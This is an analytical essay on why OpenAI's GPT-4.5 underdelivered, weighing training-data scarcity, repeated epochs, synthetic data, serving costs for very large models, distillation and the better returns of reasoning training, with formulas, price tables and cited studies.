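Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that OpenAI chose to prioritize post-training because extra compute brought better returns there. In its view, repeating this work on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time and too much of the compute OpenAI needed for experiments. OpenAI was not short of money for compute. Epoch AI estimated its R&D compute spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and projected about $9 billion for 2025.

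Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, came close to admitting that pretraining had suffered. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), he said that OpenAI had spent the past half year "supercharging" its pretraining and building up that "muscle", with a new team around it. He thought the resulting models could easily compete with Gemini 3 on pretraining. Chen did not say that any earlier run had failed, and pretraining may have weakened simply because OpenAI moved people and chips to reasoning models.

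## Had developers run out of good training text?

Unlike most hardware faults, a shortage of good training text makes the finished model worse. Many people therefore blamed the disappointing results of 2024 and 2025 on this shortage, and Sutskever's phrase "peak data" became the best-known expression of the idea.

The argument starts from the Chinchilla result that a developer with more compute should use more text as well as a bigger model. But people have written a limited amount of text worth training on. Once a developer has used it all, any further compute goes into training on the same text again or on worse text, and either improves the model less.

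All of this is true of a large enough run, but the available estimates suggest that the runs behind GPT-4.5 and its rivals weren't nearly large enough to make text in general scarce. Good code, mathematics and other specialized text may well have been scarce already.

### How many tokens a run needs

With 20 tokens per parameter, the rule of six gives

training tokens = √(20/6 × training compute)

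*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024), a study for Epoch AI, uses this formula to project the demand for text. Developers often choose a higher ratio of tokens to parameters. The leaked figures for GPT-4 (13 trillion tokens and 280 billion active parameters) imply about 46 tokens per active parameter. Villalobos and colleagues think 100 is reasonable for a company that wants to save on running costs.

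| Training compute (FLOP) | 20 tokens per parameter | 46 tokens per parameter | 100 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 18 trillion | 28 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 2.2 × 10^26 (best estimate for GPT-4.5) | 27 trillion | 41 trillion | 61 trillion |
| 10^27 | 58 trillion | 88 trillion | 129 trillion |

OpenAI has not said how much text it used to train GPT-4.5. The outside guess of 26 trillion tokens, twice GPT-4's total, is close to the lowest figure in that row.

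### How much text exists

To estimate the supply, Villalobos and colleagues started with the roughly 250 billion web pages in Google's index. They put the average page at 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token at 4 bytes, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. Their published median, from a simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion.

| Source | Median estimate (tokens) | 95% range |
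|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 trillion | 100 to 260 trillion |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Whole web, including private platforms | 3,100 trillion | 1,900 to 5,200 trillion |

Much of this text is low quality. Villalobos and colleagues judged from filtering experiments that developers could use between 10 and 40 percent of web text, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse. Applying those percentages to the medians leaves 51 to 204 trillion usable tokens on the indexed web and 13 to 52 trillion in Common Crawl.

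GPT-4.5 would therefore have needed about as much text as all the good material in Common Crawl. OpenAI also had its own web crawler and other sources, so it probably had enough text for one pass, but it can't have had much to spare. A run of 10^27 FLOP would need a bigger collection than Common Crawl or more than one pass.

In their 2024 summary, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the effective stock of text at 300 trillion tokens, allowing for several passes over the same data, with a 90 percent range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. A training run that used the whole stock would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, or 6 × 10^27 at 100 tokens per parameter. Those figures are about 230 and 27 times the best estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute.

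Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI computing, reached similar numbers in late 2024 from different assumptions. Nesov guessed that a 240-trillion-token collection from Common Crawl contained at least 50 trillion somewhat useful tokens. At 60 tokens per parameter, training on them five times would support a run of 6 × 10^27 FLOP, and training on them 15 times would support one of 5 × 10^28.

Forecasts like these have been wrong before. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and predicted that developers would use them all by 2024. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. The forecasters had underestimated how good ordinary web pages could be after careful filtering, and how well models learn from repeated text.

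But demand for text is growing much faster than supply. Training datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, while Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the indexed web grows by at most 10 percent a year. Even when the text runs out, developers can keep enlarging their models on the same data. A rough calculation from the Chinchilla formula suggests that this could help as much as up to another hundredfold increase in compute before the gains stopped.

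### What is a second reading worth?

An epoch is one complete pass through a dataset. Muennighoff and colleagues published the standard experiments on repeated epochs in 2023. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that they found negligible harm from training on the same text for up to about four epochs, compared with training on fresh text, and that further epochs brought meaningful gains until roughly the 16th and none after the 40th.

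They described the pattern by replacing the token count in the Chinchilla formula with an effective count:

effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of extra epochs, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. The first repeat is worth almost as much as new text. The total never exceeds U × (1 + R*), however many epochs follow.

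In this formula, extra repeats can be useless but not harmful. But a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorize it, and its predictions on other text get worse. For *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters. They found that each further pass through the data did more damage than the last, especially to larger models. They replaced the effective count with a penalty that grows with the number of repeats and with the model's size relative to its data.

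They then tested the formulas against each other. For 500 million different tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues gave a model with 950 million parameters and seven epochs of training, which reached a perplexity of 19.34. The new formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, and that model reached 17.73.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens by comparing each run on repeated text with runs of the same model on fresh text. A value of 1 means that a repeated token was as good as a new one. In the second epoch, the value was between 0.87 and 1.02. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs for models trained on 300 tokens per parameter.

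Chai and Xiong's results also explain why earlier studies disagreed about large models. When they gave every model the same text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion, but it hardly changed when they gave larger models proportionally more text. The first result applies to a company whose models grow while its text doesn't, so Nesov's 15 epochs are probably too many, and 5 is more realistic.

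Other researchers have found ways to get more from the same text:

- Lovelace and colleagues used a much stronger version of weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters toward zero during training. It cut their measure of overfitting by about 70 percent.
- *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined similar methods with averaging several separately trained models, and matched its baseline with 5.17 times less data.
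- *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) randomly hid parts of the input, which was worth about 1.3 times as much different text.

All of these models were tiny by commercial standards, and most of the findings appeared after OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5. The findings are better evidence about how developers can cope with a shortage of good text in future runs than about what OpenAI did in 2024.

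### What repetition could have cost GPT-4.5

The experiments still allow a rough estimate of the worst case, in which OpenAI found no new text for GPT-4.5. If GPT-4's reported 13 trillion tokens were all different, training with ten times GPT-4's compute at the same ratio of tokens to parameters would have required about 3.2 passes through them.

With the published Chinchilla constants and all-new text, the tenfold run would lower the loss by 0.041. If the repeated tokens were worth only half as much as new ones, the reduction would be 0.033, about 80 percent as large. Half is a cautious figure, because Chai and Xiong's results suggest that, at 46 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens don't fall to half the value of new ones until nearly seven epochs. Even if the repeats were worthless, the bigger model would get about 40 percent of the expected gain.

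This estimate has one serious gap, because the repetition studies that measured the penalty used dense models and GPT-4.5 was probably a mixture of experts. If only its active parameters count toward overfitting, Chai and Xiong's formula for the repetition penalty implies a loss about 0.007 higher than with fresh text, close to the estimate above. If all its parameters count, which outsiders guessed to number 4 or 5 trillion, the increase would be around 0.04, enough to cancel the whole gain. Nobody has published an experiment testing this at anything close to GPT-4.5's scale.

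OpenAI probably didn't run out of text for GPT-4.5. The model's published loss on code fell by about as much as scaling laws predict. OpenAI also said at launch that it had scaled up data along with compute, so it must have found at least some new text. A shortage of tokens therefore can't explain much of the disappointment.

### Good code was scarcer than text

A shortage of particular kinds of text is a more convincing explanation. Developers use the best text first, so the second 13 trillion tokens are probably worse than the first 13 trillion. The scaling laws don't account for this drop in quality.

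Bloomberg's sources had already complained of a lack of code. In *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, Seetharaman (2024) reported for The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI couldn't find enough high-quality public data and had begun to create its own. According to TechSpot, OpenAI hired people to write new code and solve math problems for Orion to learn from.

This is a slow way to produce text. In TechSpot's example, a thousand people each writing 5,000 words a day would need months to produce a billion tokens, or 160 days at 0.8 words per token. A billion tokens is less than 0.004 percent of the 27 trillion that GPT-4.5 would have needed. Since the examples would add so little text, OpenAI must have wanted them for their quality.

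A shortage of good code would help explain why GPT-4.5 improved so much at recalling facts and so little at repairing software. But it can't be the whole reason, because OpenAI would have faced the same shortage when it built o3-mini, which was far better at repairing software. Reinforcement learning creates its own training material, so a company short of good code had another way to make progress.

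### Did synthetic text hold Orion back?

OpenAI also trained Orion partly on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, citing The Information, names those models as GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1. An OpenAI employee warned that Orion might end up "resembling those older models in certain aspects".

Some retellings reported this risk as something that had already happened. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* says OpenAI found that synthetic data had made Orion too similar to earlier models. The version that describes only a risk is probably closer to what the employee said. Neither version gives a measurement or the share of Orion's training text that was synthetic.

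Training on GPT-4's output is a reasonable worry, because a model learns to predict whatever text it is given, including the mistakes and habits of the model that wrote it. No model can predict GPT-4's text better than one that behaves exactly like GPT-4. If much of the training text came from GPT-4, a bigger model would use some of its capacity to imitate a weaker one.

In the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI wrote that it had developed alignment techniques for training larger models "with data derived from smaller models". This confirms that GPT-4.5 learned from smaller models, but alignment is normally part of post-training, so it doesn't confirm that OpenAI used their output in pretraining.

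Later research suggests that a model can surpass the model that wrote some of its training text, if developers mix that text well with ordinary web text. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, trained models on educational web pages and on versions of such pages that another model had rewritten as tutorials, tables, math explanations or lists of questions and answers. The share of rewritten text that worked best for predicting general web text rose with compute, from under 10 percent at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32 percent at 10^22 FLOP.

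Their largest model, with 22 billion parameters, predicted text better than its rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. It was still slightly worse on average and much worse on code. (The rewriter had seen far more code during its own training.)

In another experiment, Roberts and colleagues used only 5 billion tokens of human text. A model with 3 billion parameters got worse after three epochs on this text alone. They then had a model of the same size, trained on the same text, write the new versions of it. At every model size they tried, adding these versions to the training data gave better results than the best run on human text alone, even though no information came from outside the 5 billion tokens.

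These rewrites stayed close to human documents, so they preserved human knowledge. OpenAI may have had worse results if it used more of GPT-4's free-form writing. It was also working two years earlier, without a scaling law for how much synthetic text to add. Synthetic data could therefore have hurt Orion, but the evidence that it did is one employee's secondhand remark.

### The October 2023 cutoff

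A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its developer says it has little or no information. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists a cutoff of October 1, 2023, the same date OpenAI gives for GPT-4o, which came out nine months earlier. Some readers took this as a sign that OpenAI had run out of new text or was avoiding it.

The schedule is a simpler explanation for the cutoff. The GPT-4.5 team prepared for about a year before the run began, apparently in May 2024. The cutoff falls midway through that preparation, when the team would have needed a fixed collection of text for its trial runs. Training and post-training then took months.

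OpenAI could also have wanted to keep out web pages written by AI. For this reason, Roberts and colleagues kept only pages archived before 2023. But ChatGPT had been public for ten months by October 2023, so a company mainly worried about AI-written pages would probably have chosen an earlier cutoff.

Including the seven months between the cutoff and the start of training would have added little text. If the web grows by at most 10 percent a year, those months would have made the collection at most about 6 percent larger. By the Chinchilla formula, this would have lowered the loss by around 0.001. Users noticed that the old cutoff left GPT-4.5 without information about recent events, but the cutoff is almost no evidence about whether OpenAI had enough data.

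The published cutoff date also doesn't rule out later additions. Newly written math problems contain no news, so OpenAI could have added them in the summer of 2024 without changing the cutoff. The Journal's account of new data during the run suggests it may have done so.

### What researchers at OpenAI and Google thought

The GPT-4.5 team considered data a bottleneck. "We're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce," one member said, according to Deciphr AI. Elsewhere in the recorded conversation, a team member said that OpenAI had mostly lacked compute until GPT-4, but that from GPT-4.5 on it was "much more data bound" for "some aspects of the data". That fits a shortage of particular kinds of text better than a general shortage.

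The team also discussed how little a model learns from each token. One member said that GPT models use data well but that there is a limit to how deep an insight they can gain from it. According to Weights & Biases, the team estimated that language models need about 100,000 times as much data as people to learn the same things. A company with trillions of unused tokens can therefore still be short of data in this sense.

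Sebastian Borgeaud, a Google researcher who worked on Chinchilla and later helped lead pretraining for Gemini 3, discussed on a podcast a move from an era of "infinite data" to a data-limited one. According to the episode's description, *DeepMind Gemini 3 Lead* (2025), choosing and measuring data now matter as much as collecting huge amounts of it.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, didn't quite believe that developers were running out of pretraining data, according to an attendee's notes from a question session after Gemini 3's release. He pointed out that Google had trained Gemini on only a portion of its video. He also described spending a lot of time filtering out bad data, including text from weaker models.

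Dean and Borgeaud may not disagree much, since Google can have plenty of unused video and still need to be careful with its text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the world's video is equivalent to 1,350 trillion text tokens, 2.6 times their median estimate for the indexed web. That doesn't show whether training on video would help a model write better code. Google is in a much better position than OpenAI to find out because it owns YouTube.

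The GPT-4.5 team expected progress on data to come from many small improvements, "10% here, 20% there", as it had with compute. Another run with ten times the compute needs about 3.2 times as much text. A dozen 10 percent improvements in how much a model learns from each token, or six or seven 20 percent improvements, would compound to about the same gain without any new text.

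## Why was a model of this size hard to sell?

In April 2025, OpenAI charged developers about 90 cents to have GPT-4.5 summarize a 10,000-token document in 1,000 tokens. The same task cost about 3 cents on GPT-4.1, the model OpenAI recommended instead.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | The whole request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | $75 | $150 | $0.90 |
| o1 | $15 | $60 | $0.21, plus its reasoning |
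| GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10 | $0.035 |
| GPT-4.1 | $2 | $8 | $0.028 |

Someone who asks a few questions a day would hardly notice the difference in price. But a company that summarizes a million documents a year would pay $900,000 for GPT-4.5 instead of $28,000, so each summary would have to be worth 87 cents more to the company.

### What it takes to write a token

To write one token, the chips do about two arithmetic operations for each active parameter. They also have to fetch the parameters from memory, because the circuits that do the arithmetic can hold only a tiny part of the model. The chips can do both jobs at once, so the slower one sets the pace. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a formula for dense models. Adapted to a mixture of experts, it says that the chip time per token is the larger of

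(2 × active parameters) / arithmetic speed

and

(total parameters × bytes per parameter) / (memory speed × batch size)

The batch size is the number of requests the chips process together. Once the chips have fetched the parameters, they can use them to generate the next token for every request in the batch. In a mixture-of-experts model, different requests need different experts, so a large batch needs nearly all of the parameters.

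OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4.5's size or design, so the next table uses a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters, 600 billion of them active, which is close to some outsiders' guesses. The model stores each parameter in one byte and runs on H100 chips rented at $2 an hour each.

| Batch size | Cost of fetching parameters, per million tokens | Cost of arithmetic, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
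| 30 | $28 | $0.33 |
| 300 | $2.80 | $0.33 |
| 3,000 | $0.28 | $0.33 |
| 30,000 | $0.03 | $0.33 |

In each row, only the larger cost counts. A token costs about 80 times as much with 30 requests at a time as with 3,000. Reiner Pope, who worked on Google's AI chips and now runs the chip company MatX, said in an April 2026 lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast that serving users one by one can cost a thousand times more than batching them. By his rule of thumb, the two costs are equal when the batch size is 300 times the ratio of total to active parameters. That is 300 for a dense model and 2,500 for the invented mixture of experts, so a mixture of experts needs more customers to be cheap to serve.

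Real costs are several times higher, partly because chips run below their rated speeds and must also fetch a stored record of each request's earlier text, which can't be shared across requests.

Output usually costs more than input because the model has to fetch its parameters for every token of a reply, while a single fetch lets it read thousands of tokens of a prompt at once.

### Too big for one server

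The hypothetical model's parameters take up 5 trillion bytes. An H100 has 80 billion bytes of memory, so storing them alone would take 63 chips. But Nvidia's servers of that generation linked only eight chips by fast connections, and Pope says that links between such groups are typically about eight times slower.

A company can still run the model by giving each server some of its layers. The servers then take turns on each token, so only eight chips are fetching parameters for it at any moment. Eight H100s need about 190 milliseconds to fetch 5 trillion bytes, which limits each user to roughly five tokens per second. (Some tricks get around this limit, such as guessing several tokens ahead and checking the guesses together.)

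Linking more chips doesn't remove the problem, because the chips have to combine their partial results several times in every layer, and this takes longer as the group grows. Erdil calculates that beyond a certain number, extra chips make the model slower, even with an unlimited budget.

GPT-4.5 was slow. The summary that Willison requested on launch day came out at about 8 tokens per second, counting the time the model took to read the input. A drawing of a pelican on a bicycle took 112 seconds. GPT-4o normally ran at 100 to 150 tokens per second, though heavy launch-day demand may have made GPT-4.5 slower than usual.

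### Dense or a mixture of experts?

Several outside analysts think GPT-4.5 was a mixture of experts, though people often call it a dense model. The Algorithmic Bridge cited OpenAI's earlier models, which were mixtures of experts. It also repeated a guess, which it called "pure speculation", of 1 trillion active parameters and 10 to 15 trillion in total. Other outsiders guessed 4 or 5 trillion in total.

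The training compute makes a dense model of that size unlikely. At the best estimate of 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI could have trained a dense model with 4.5 trillion parameters on only about 8 trillion tokens, which is less than two tokens per parameter and less text than GPT-4 reportedly had. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a dense model with about 1.4 trillion parameters. So GPT-4.5 could have been dense only if it was much smaller than most people guessed.

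A mixture of experts would also fit OpenAI's usual practice. Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* describes OpenAI's models as sparser than Anthropic's, meaning they use a smaller share of their parameters for each token. But this describes the two companies' models in general and doesn't show which design OpenAI used in 2024.

The price is poor evidence of the size. Some of the guesses started from the high price, so they can't also explain it.

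### Why the price wasn't the cost

GPT-4.5's output price of $150 per million tokens was far above the chip costs in the table, even at a batch size of only 30. If OpenAI's real costs were similar, it could have made a large profit on a busy copy of the model.

A copy of the model with few users, however, can lose money. To hold the hypothetical model and its users' text, a company might need ten servers, or 80 chips, which would cost $160 an hour whether anyone used them or not. At $150 per million output tokens, and ignoring income from input, the copy would have to generate about 300 tokens per second to cover that cost. If each user received 8 tokens per second, about 37 people would have to be receiving answers at all times. A popular model would easily manage this, but a high price keeps customers away, which makes the batches smaller and each token more expensive to produce.

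OpenAI also had a reason to discourage customers, since Altman had said it was out of GPUs. If OpenAI wanted every chip serving GPT-4.5 for research or for its cheaper models, the true cost of using those chips was what they could have earned or achieved there, not $2 an hour.

OpenAI seems to have based GPT-4.5's prices on more than its costs. Output from GPT-4o and o1 cost four times as much as input, and Pope remembers a usual range of three to five times, but output from GPT-4.5 cost only twice as much. GPT-4.5's input was therefore unusually expensive relative to its output, and it made up 75 of the 90 cents for the summary. OpenAI has published neither its costs nor its sales, so outsiders can't tell how much of the price was profit, how much was meant to limit demand, and how much covered idle chips.

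### Smaller models trained on more text

By the time GPT-4.5 came out, the rest of the industry had been shrinking its models for almost two years. The largest models had grown from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to a reported 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. Erdil (2024) estimated in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that GPT-4o had only about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

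The companies had not disclosed these sizes, so Erdil inferred them from price and speed. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo generated at most about 55 tokens per second, and GPT-4o was roughly twice as fast. Erdil compared these figures with a model of how quickly and cheaply chips could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it, and concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size. He warned that this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

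The speed is better evidence than the price, because a company can sell at a loss but can't make its memory chips faster. Open models also showed that small models had become good enough. Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored higher than the original GPT-4 on a broad set of benchmarks.

The Chinchilla rule ignores the cost of running a model after training. The corrected Chinchilla formula shows how much more text a smaller model needs to reach the same loss, with the compute-optimal model as 1:

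| Parameters | Training text | Training compute | Serving compute per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 | 6.4 | 2.1 | 1/3 |
| 1/4 | 18 | 4.6 | 1/4 |

A model half the size can match the original with only about a quarter more training compute, and each answer costs half as much. Shrinking the model further soon takes much more compute, and below about a seventh of the original size, no amount of training text is enough to match it.

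Training takes six operations per parameter per token, and serving takes two. By that count, the half-sized model uses less compute overall once it has processed about 1.6 times as many tokens for users as the larger model was trained on. For a run with 27 trillion training tokens, that is 43 trillion. Pope guesses that a leading model handles 50 million tokens per second. At that rate, the model would reach 43 trillion in ten days.

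By similar reasoning, he estimates that today's models may be trained on 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends for their size. He assumes that companies spend about equal amounts on pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving, and his other inputs are round guesses, so the true figure could be very different. Still, it is hard to dispute that any model with many users would be trained on more text than the rule recommends.

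This remedy would have been hard to apply to GPT-4.5. A model half its size would have needed about 68 trillion tokens to reach the same loss, which is probably more good text than Common Crawl holds. OpenAI would have had to find other sources or train on the same text more than once.

### Using the large model as a teacher

A company can also profit from a large model through distillation, by selling a smaller model that learns from it. Erdil thought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably both learned from larger models. When GPT-4.5 was released, The Algorithmic Bridge argued that OpenAI should keep such models to itself and distill them, because most of its 400 million weekly users would choose a fast model over a big one.

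If a company had the invented model write 100 billion tokens of examples, they would cost $15 million at GPT-4.5's list price. At the table's $2.80 per million tokens, the computing would cost $280,000, or perhaps a few million dollars if the chips ran far below their rated speeds. The Wall Street Journal put the computing cost of one of OpenAI's large training runs at around half a billion dollars, so the examples would add very little to the cost of such a run.

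A teacher model also avoids the problem of quiet hours, when too few requests arrive to fill a batch. Nobody is waiting for its answers, so the company can collect thousands of prompts and run them in full batches at any hour. A model that is too slow and too little used to sell may therefore still be economical to run in-house.

Whether distillation pays back the cost of training GPT-4.5 depends on how much more it improves the smaller model than other methods would. If reinforcement learning or better data would give the same improvement, a company doesn't need an expensive teacher model. OpenAI hasn't said how much its later models learned from GPT-4.5, so public accounts of the run's returns leave out this part of the model's value.

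Selling the model lets competitors train their own models on its outputs too. A high price offers some protection, since a rival would have to pay the $15 million, but keeping the model in-house is safer.

### Reasoning makes size more expensive

Users pay the output price for a reasoning model's chain of thought. If the model that summarized the document had first written 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the request would have cost $2.40 instead of 90 cents at GPT-4.5's prices, and 13.5 cents at GPT-4o's.

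The wait would have been worse, since 11,000 tokens take 23 minutes at 8 tokens per second and less than two minutes at 100. Erdil notes that companies used to consider a model fast enough if it kept up with a human reader. That standard is far too low for a model that writes ten tokens of reasoning for each one it shows, and he thought this had led OpenAI in particular to shrink its models. The company also pays for reasoning before a model has any customers, because the model must generate huge numbers of attempts during reinforcement learning.

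Agents add a further cost because they reread the same files and earlier steps each time they act. Companies store the model's calculations on that text and charge a lower price, called the cached input price, when the text comes up again. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI charged $37.50 per million cached tokens, half the normal input price. An agent that took 50 steps and reread 50,000 cached tokens at each one would have cost about $94 for rereading alone. The same rereading costs 50 cents on Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's large model of November 2026.

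### Bigger racks and lower prices

Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, came in racks that link 72 chips instead of eight. Pope says this was mostly a decision to build whole racks rather than small servers, and there had been no great technical barrier to doing so. All 72 chips can fetch parameters at the same time, and each has more than twice the memory speed of an H100. Together they could fetch the hypothetical model's 5 trillion bytes in about 9 milliseconds, instead of 190.

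NVIDIA, which sells the chips, advertises costs per token 15 to 35 times lower on Blackwell systems than on the previous generation. It measured this on an open model with 120 billion parameters, small enough to fit in one server of the previous generation, so the figures don't measure the benefit for a model with trillions of parameters.

These racks were only becoming available in 2025, slightly too late for GPT-4.5. In the lecture, the host Dwarkesh Patel suggested that waiting for them might explain why models had hardly grown since GPT-4. He also wondered whether Google's early success with Gemini came from its own chips, which it had long linked in large groups. Pope agreed that the racks helped a great deal, mainly by making large models faster, but he wasn't sure how much of Google's success such hardware explained. Hardware was probably not the whole problem, because Google had the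 linked chips and still released no Ultra version of Gemini 1.5 or 2.0.

Large models became much cheaper in 2026. The last column gives the cost of summarizing the same 10,000-token document in 1,000 tokens, without any reasoning.

| Model | Date | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | The whole request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $75 | $150 | $0.90 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First half of 2026 | $25 | $125 | $0.375 |
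| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $10 | $50 | $0.15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 | $50 | $0.15 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 | $40 | $0.12 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 | $40 | $0.12 |

At first, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. According to WaveSpeedAI, a leaked draft of the model's announcement called it "very expensive for us to serve". A few months later, Anthropic priced its successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at less than half its price. It then cut prices by another fifth (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The OpenAI prices come from OpenRouter's *GPT-6 Astra* and *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

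Neither company has published the sizes of these models, so the table can't show that a model as large as GPT-4.5 became 7.5 times cheaper to run. Competition also contributed to the lower prices. GPT-6 Astra was priced exactly the same as Fable 5, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's November cut eight days later. The two companies use different models and chips, so their running costs are unlikely to have matched both times.

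The speeds suggest, however, that serving did improve. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* measured 103 tokens per second, about 13 times the rate of Willison's summary. At its highest setting, the model produced 275 million output tokens on Artificial Analysis' main set of tests, compared with a median of 72.8 million for similar models, and each task cost $26.54. At GPT-4.5's price, the output alone would have cost $41,000 instead of $11,000.

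A model with a high price per token can still cost less per task. On a test of whether a model's code is good enough to add to real software, Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task at its "High" setting. Opus 5.5, a Claude model that costs half as much per token, cost $12.82 per task at its maximum setting for nearly the same score, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The saving disappears if the buyer lets Fable 5.2, the larger model, think for as long as possible. At its maximum setting, it cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than it had at a cheaper one.

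GPT-4.5 had little chance to make up for its price by needing fewer tokens or fewer attempts. It already answered without reasoning, so there were few tokens left to save, and a developer could attempt the summary 25 times on GPT-4o for the price of one attempt on GPT-4.5.

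## Did reasoning training give more for the same money?

By the time GPT-4.5 came out, OpenAI had a much cheaper way to improve a model than making it bigger. It could use reinforcement learning to train an existing base model to reason. Pretraining may therefore have worked about as well as before, and looked like a waste of money only because reasoning training improved models so much more per dollar.

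### The cheapest compute to add

Before reasoning models, developers used about 100 units of compute on pretraining for every unit on post-training. Tripling post-training raises the total from 101 units to 103, while tripling pretraining raises it to 301. Epoch AI argues that the new reasoning methods made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining. If so, OpenAI could get the same improvement with a hundredth of the extra compute.

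In a January 2025 passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, Dario Amodei wrote that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on this kind of reinforcement learning was "enough to get huge gains", and that companies were quickly moving toward spending hundreds of millions and billions.

Reasoning training is a better bargain when a developer is spending little on reinforcement learning. The table shows how total training compute changes when a developer multiplies the compute for either pretraining or reinforcement learning by ten and keeps the other the same.

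| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining | Ten times more reinforcement learning | Ten times more pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Total × 1.09 | Total × 9.9 |
| 10% | Total × 1.8 | Total × 9.2 |
| 100% | Total × 5.5 | Total × 5.5 |
| 1,000% | Total × 9.2 | Total × 1.8 |

In early 2025 most companies were probably somewhere near the top of this table, where a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning costs almost nothing.

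### Where the tenfold saving comes from

Epoch AI also estimates that reasoning methods let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its hypothetical example, a company that once needed $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training now needs only $20 million and $2 million. In its notes, Epoch AI puts the cost of training GPT-4.5 slightly below that of Grok 4, which was around $500 million.

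The factor of ten is better supported. It comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which compares o1 with GPT-4o, which OpenAI probably used as the base for o1. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's ordinary GPT models to their benchmark scores. It used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1, then divided that by GPT-4o's compute. On the GPQA science questions, the ratio was about nine.

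Multiplying Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o's training compute by nine gives 0.9 × 10^26 to 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The best estimate for GPT-4.5, 2.2 × 10^26, is near the middle of that range. So on this test, reasoning training was worth about as much as the whole step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI thinks reasoning training added less than 20 percent to the training compute.

Across other tests and pairs of models, the estimated saving ranged from none to a hundredfold, with tenfold as the central estimate. The pairs are partly guesswork. For Anthropic, Epoch AI had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October version of 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The curves also leave out other improvements in training methods, which could make the estimates too low, and they are based on only a few models.

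The comparison also combines the gains from reasoning training and longer thinking, which a company pays for differently. Epoch AI found that the two contributed about equally in Claude's case, so if together they are worth a factor of ten, each is worth a factor of about 3.2. The company pays for the training once but for the thinking every time someone asks a question, and extended thinking multiplied Claude's output by 10 to 20. Higher running costs therefore offset some of the saving on pretraining.

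About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no gain from reasoning. Reasoning models were little better than other models at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction, and OpenAI reportedly found o1-preview hardly better than GPT-4o at personal writing and editing. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, and most benchmarks are of this kind, so an average over benchmarks probably overstates the benefit of reasoning training.

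GPT-4.5's strengths, factual recall and writing, were mostly in areas where reasoning helped least. But on AidanBench, which tests creative answers to open-ended questions, o1 and even o3-mini beat GPT-4.5.

### Did GPT-5 really use less compute?

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the best-known product of this change in spending. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5, but acknowledges that the exact numbers are uncertain. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model.

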